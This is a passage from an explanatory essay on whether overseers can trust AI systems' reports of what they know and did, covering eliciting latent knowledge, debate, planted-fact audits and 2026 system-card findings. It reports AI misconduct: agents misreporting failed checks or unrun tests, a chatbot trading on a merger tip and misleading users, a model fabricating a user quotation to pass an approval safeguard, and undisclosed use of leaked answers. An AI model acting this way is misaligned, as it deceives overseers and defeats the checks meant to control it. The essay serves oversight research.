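3. Its reports are reliable only on questions the overseers could have checked themselves.
4. So the reports add least where the overseers need them most.

### How far the premises hold

AI systems already act on information their overseers don't have, but much of it is mundane. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that concludes a required safety check has failed and then reports a pass. As tasks become more complex, supervisors can't easily reconstruct everything an agent did, so they rely on its reports to decide whether to accept a result or step in. In this example, a person could still find the truth by rereading the agent's records. Christiano had in mind a harder case, in which the model knows something a person couldn't learn from the records.

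Developers could avoid the harder case by not building systems that choose plans people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues considered this but worried that such systems might be so effective that someone would deploy them despite the risk.

Besides using measurements and a model's reports, overseers can read logs, probe the model's activations, or wait for the consequences of its actions. These sources reduce their dependence on its reports, though none covers every question.

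The premise about reliability is the least certain. Accuracy may decline gradually instead of dropping sharply where humans can no longer check the answers, as it did when Hase and colleagues trained a model on easier and easier questions. Reports can also be useful when a person could check them. If an analyst needs a week to check a claim, a reporter that gives the same answer in a second saves that week. A human simulator can do this as well as a direct translator can, but its reports are limited to what a careful person would conclude from the same evidence.

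### A stock purchase before a merger

If the person overseeing the AI in Christiano's merger example saw only a purchase order and some public information, a full report from the AI would tell them much more. In the table below, the merger and the month of talks come from *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, and the other details are invented.

| Question about the world | Answer in a full report | What the overseer could do |
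|---|---|---|
| What is likely to happen to this company? | It will probably announce a merger within weeks; if the deal fails, the price will fall by about 15% | Decide how much money to risk |
| What have its executives been doing? | They have been in talks with the other company for a month | Ask a lawyer whether the firm may trade on this |
| What evidence is there of the talks? | Flight records and a leaked calendar | Check the flights, and find out how the AI got the calendar |

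The overseer doesn't need to know how the AI weighed these facts. The leaked calendar alone is enough reason to pause the purchase until somebody has looked into it.

A human simulator would instead report what an analyst might conclude from only the order and the public accounts, which is that the stock is cheap for the company's earnings. The stock may in fact be cheap. The purchase makes money when the companies announce the merger, so the overseer has no reason to go back and ask about a leak.

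In a 2023 demonstration reported by Fortune (2023), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had a GPT-4 chatbot play an investment manager for a fictional company in financial trouble. A user told the bot about a surprise merger that was likely to send a stock soaring. The bot traded on the tip and then misled its users about it. Anyone could check the bot's account against the tip because it was in the conversation. If an AI inferred the merger from scattered records instead, there would be no such message to check.

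### Choosing among plans that look perfect

Overseers face a bigger risk when they use their measurements to choose among many plans. As an invented example, suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans for guarding the diamond. Ten produce false measurements, for instance by tampering with the camera, and all ten look perfect. Of the other 990, only about ten (1%) look perfect, because footage of real events usually shows some small fault. About half of the plans that look perfect therefore produce false measurements.

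If the overseers picked a plan at random, they would have a 1% chance of picking a bad one. If they pick from the plans that look perfect, the chance is:

10 / (10 + 9.9) ≈ 50%

Choosing among plans that look perfect makes picking a bad one 50 times as likely, because every bad plan looks perfect and 99% of the others don't. A stricter standard could make this worse. If all ten bad plans still met it but only 0.1% of the others did, 91% of the plans that passed would be bad. The danger is smaller when more of the other plans look perfect. If half of them did, only about 2% of the plans that passed would be bad.

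Suppose the overseers ask, for each of the 20 perfect-looking plans, whether the camera would show what is really happening. A direct translator answers "no" for the ten plans that fool the camera and "yes" for the rest. The overseers discard those ten, and the share of bad plans falls from 50% to zero. Christiano and colleagues point out that the overseers can reject a plan after one "no", even if nobody understands how the tampering works.

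A human simulator answers "yes" for all 20 plans, because they all look perfect, and the share of bad plans stays at 50%. The overseers learn nothing, because they already used the footage to choose these plans. They may become more confident, since the reporter's answers seem to confirm what they saw.

### Why the failure would be silent

Developers usually discover that a model performs badly by testing it on questions with known answers. To expose a human simulator, they need questions whose true answers differ from what people would conclude, and they need to know those answers. In the translation experiment, bilingual speakers can supply them. But *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* notes that in the cases that matter most, nobody will be able to tell whether the answers in the grid's last cell are honest. Developers therefore couldn't label the test set they would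 need to detect the failure in those cases.

Suppose a developer unknowingly replaced a direct translator with a human simulator. Accuracy on the test set would stay the same, because both answer checkable questions correctly. Reviewers might prefer the simulator because it would never contradict their impression of what happened. The translator would sometimes report a theft that nobody could see, and a reviewer who trusted the footage might mark that as an error.

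The theorem by Friedl and colleagues shows that more feedback of the same kind can't rule this out. Some failures would be discovered eventually. For example, the owner might try to sell the diamond and learn that it is a fake, but by then the thief would be long gone. A failure with no consequences that people can recognise might never be discovered.

### Helping people check more

One response is scalable oversight, which uses AI assistants to increase the number of questions people can check. In debate, one form of this, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. The judge may be able to verify a claim even if they couldn't have done the work behind it, just as a reader can follow a proof they couldn't have found.

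*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a correct verdict and accurate statements don't guarantee that the judge gets a fair picture. The debaters can still choose how to frame the evidence and which extra information to include. In the merger example, the judge could correctly decide whether the purchase will make money without either side mentioning the talks.

Christiano still believed in 2021 that some method of this general type would be necessary. But he had come to think that such methods would sometimes need neural networks to translate a model's thinking into human language. He wrote in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that using networks this way brings back many of the difficulties of training on checkable questions.

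Developers could instead design a predictor that has to put its reasoning into words. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that reasons about hidden facts through explicit statements in natural language. It uses the same language for facts people can observe and facts they can't, which the paper argues will let it handle questions unlike any in its training. "The executives are in talks" would then be a readable step in predicting the merger. The paper calls this only a partial answer, because the system's non-verbal internal representations could contain beliefs it never states.

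Overseers can also improve their measurements. Christiano and colleagues favoured many independent sensors but didn't want to rely on them, since a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all. They also thought it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers two related hopes, that an AI could help design sensors or experiments that reveal tampering and that covert tampering might resemble the visible kind. It gives counterexamples to the proposals it examines, but these show only that a method can fail, so extra sensors may still catch many real problems.

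### Planting known facts

Auditors can create hidden facts themselves, so they know the right answers. Anthropic's AuditBench, for example, is a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, which researchers use to measure how well auditing methods work.

The overseer of a trading AI could test for a gap between using and reporting by planting evidence of fictional merger talks in a simulated market. If the AI buys the shares but doesn't mention the talks when asked, it has the gap. If it reports all of 100 planted facts, the overseer can be about 95% confident that it omits fewer than 3% of such facts, since a model that omitted 3% would report all 100 only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

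That figure applies only to facts like the planted ones. People invented those facts and can understand them, so the test doesn't cover knowledge that people couldn't have worked out. A capable model might also recognise the planted evidence as a test.

Anthropic's *Believe It or Not* found that fine-tuning a model on artificial documents does not always give it genuine beliefs. A model that fails to report a fact planted this way may therefore never have believed it.

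### Waiting for the answer

People can eventually check some questions that they can't check at first. Nobody outside the two companies can confirm the talks today, but later filings may show when they began. If overseers store the AI's reports, they can compare them with the filings to see whether it had reported the talks or only said that the stock was cheap. They can also use the results to test or train later reporters.

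The answer may arrive too late to prevent harm, and some questions are never answered. Training on later verdicts could also produce a reporter that predicts what people will believe in six months. This would be an improvement for mergers, which become public. But if nobody ever discovers that the diamond was stolen, such a reporter would still describe it as safe.

### Weighing a report by its track record

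Overseers can treat a report as evidence and measure how strong it is. In its work on confessions, for example, OpenAI measured how often models misbehaved and then failed to admit it.

Even a flawed reporter can help a great deal. Suppose it catches 80% of the bad plans in the example above and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. Of the 20 plans that look perfect, two bad ones and about 9.4 others remain, so the share of bad plans falls from 50% to about 18%.

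But the 80% could only be measured on tampering that people can detect. If the reporter catches only 20% of the tampering that fools people, eight bad plans remain and the share is 46%. Overseers who relied on the measured rate would still believe the share was 18%. Asking the same question repeatedly wouldn't help if the reporter made the same mistake each time.

A model's report of tampering deserves more weight than its report that a plan is safe. A human simulator and a direct translator would both report that a safe plan is safe, so this answer does little to show which one the overseers have. But a human simulator would almost never report tampering in a plan that looks perfect. Such a report is therefore strong evidence of tampering if false alarms are rare, as they were when Li and colleagues trained a model to report its secret goals.

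### Models' own answers in 2026 audits

Developers already use models' answers in their safety assessments, often on questions whose answers they can check in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a review by an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and access to many internal discussions, then asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important.

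The reviewing model found the draft accurate but listed some omissions. These included two observations by outside partners that Anthropic had internally grouped with an incident in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment. Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions and said it needed the partners' approval to describe the two observations. An earlier Anthropic system card also included a review by Claude. Staff can check such a review against the same documents, so it saves them work without requiring them to trust the model.

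The card also measures how often a model's final account of a training task contradicts what the model did. On tasks shared by several models, an automated classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

Omissions seem to be much more common than false statements. In a separate test, Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions had leaked into the files, and Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a low rate of false statements isn't enough for oversight. A trading AI could leave out the merger without saying anything false.

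In one case, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 wrote two versions of a computer opponent for a browser game. It told the user that the second version won decisively in its runs, though it had no way to run code in that conversation. Anthropic then used a tool that converts a model's activations into written explanations. The explanations for the words of the false claim included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

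The model therefore seems to have represented the claim as false while making it. The tool can make mistakes, but here the conversation shows that no run took place. If nobody could check a claim, auditors would have to decide whether to believe the model's answer or the tool's explanation of the model's activations.

A safeguard that relies on a model's report can fail if the report is false. During Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1, for example, a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model satisfied it by supplying a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic found such attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and it could identify this one because it had a record of what the user wrote.

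Anthropic also asks its models questions that nobody can currently check, such as how they feel about their circumstances. Mythos 5.1's average rating of its situation was 4.41 out of 7, slightly above neutral. But 93.9% of its responses included the caveat that it might be answering positively only because of its training. When Anthropic interviewed versions of it during training, it also said it would hedge criticism of the company because "the audience is also the trainer".

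Anthropic doubts that the model's caution comes from advanced self-awareness and suggests that the model may have learned it from discussions of the problem in its training data. The company had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so it measured how consistent they were and how much leading questions changed them. These measurements can expose careless or easily influenced answers, but a model could repeat a trained answer as consistently as an honest one.

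Developers acknowledge some of these limits. In a July 2026 study of models that sabotaged code or helped with fraud, Anthropic treated the models' written reasoning cautiously and examined how their behaviour changed in similar runs. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, and six days later added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

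### When asking is good enough

For many purposes, asking the model what it did works well and takes far less time than rereading a day of its work. Even if Mythos 5.1's reports contradict its actions several times as often as the measured rate of 0.18%, they would still be accurate enough for most routine tasks, as long as supervisors also ask what the reports leave out. Supervisors can check a random sample of reports to see whether this remains true.

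There is also some evidence that the gap shrinks as models improve. According to Anthropic, the rate of clear contradictions across each model's full training fell from about 0.45% for Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for Fable 5, though the two models were trained on different tasks. In Villuri and colleagues' tests of logical arguments, larger models' answers contained nearly everything a probe could find. If the gap also shrinks on questions people can't check, asking a model what it knows could become one of the easiest and most useful forms of oversight.

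But models don't always become more honest as they become more capable. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, which introduced the MASK test of honesty under pressure, reports that larger models aren't necessarily more honest. Mythos 5.1 scored lower on that test than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to comply when instructed to claim, for example, that the moon landing was fake, even though its written reasoning described the claim as false.

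The falling rate of contradictions was also measured only on tasks where Anthropic could compare a report with a record. The decline is a good reason to check routine work less, but it is weak support for approving an irreversible plan when the model's report is the only evidence that the plan is safe.
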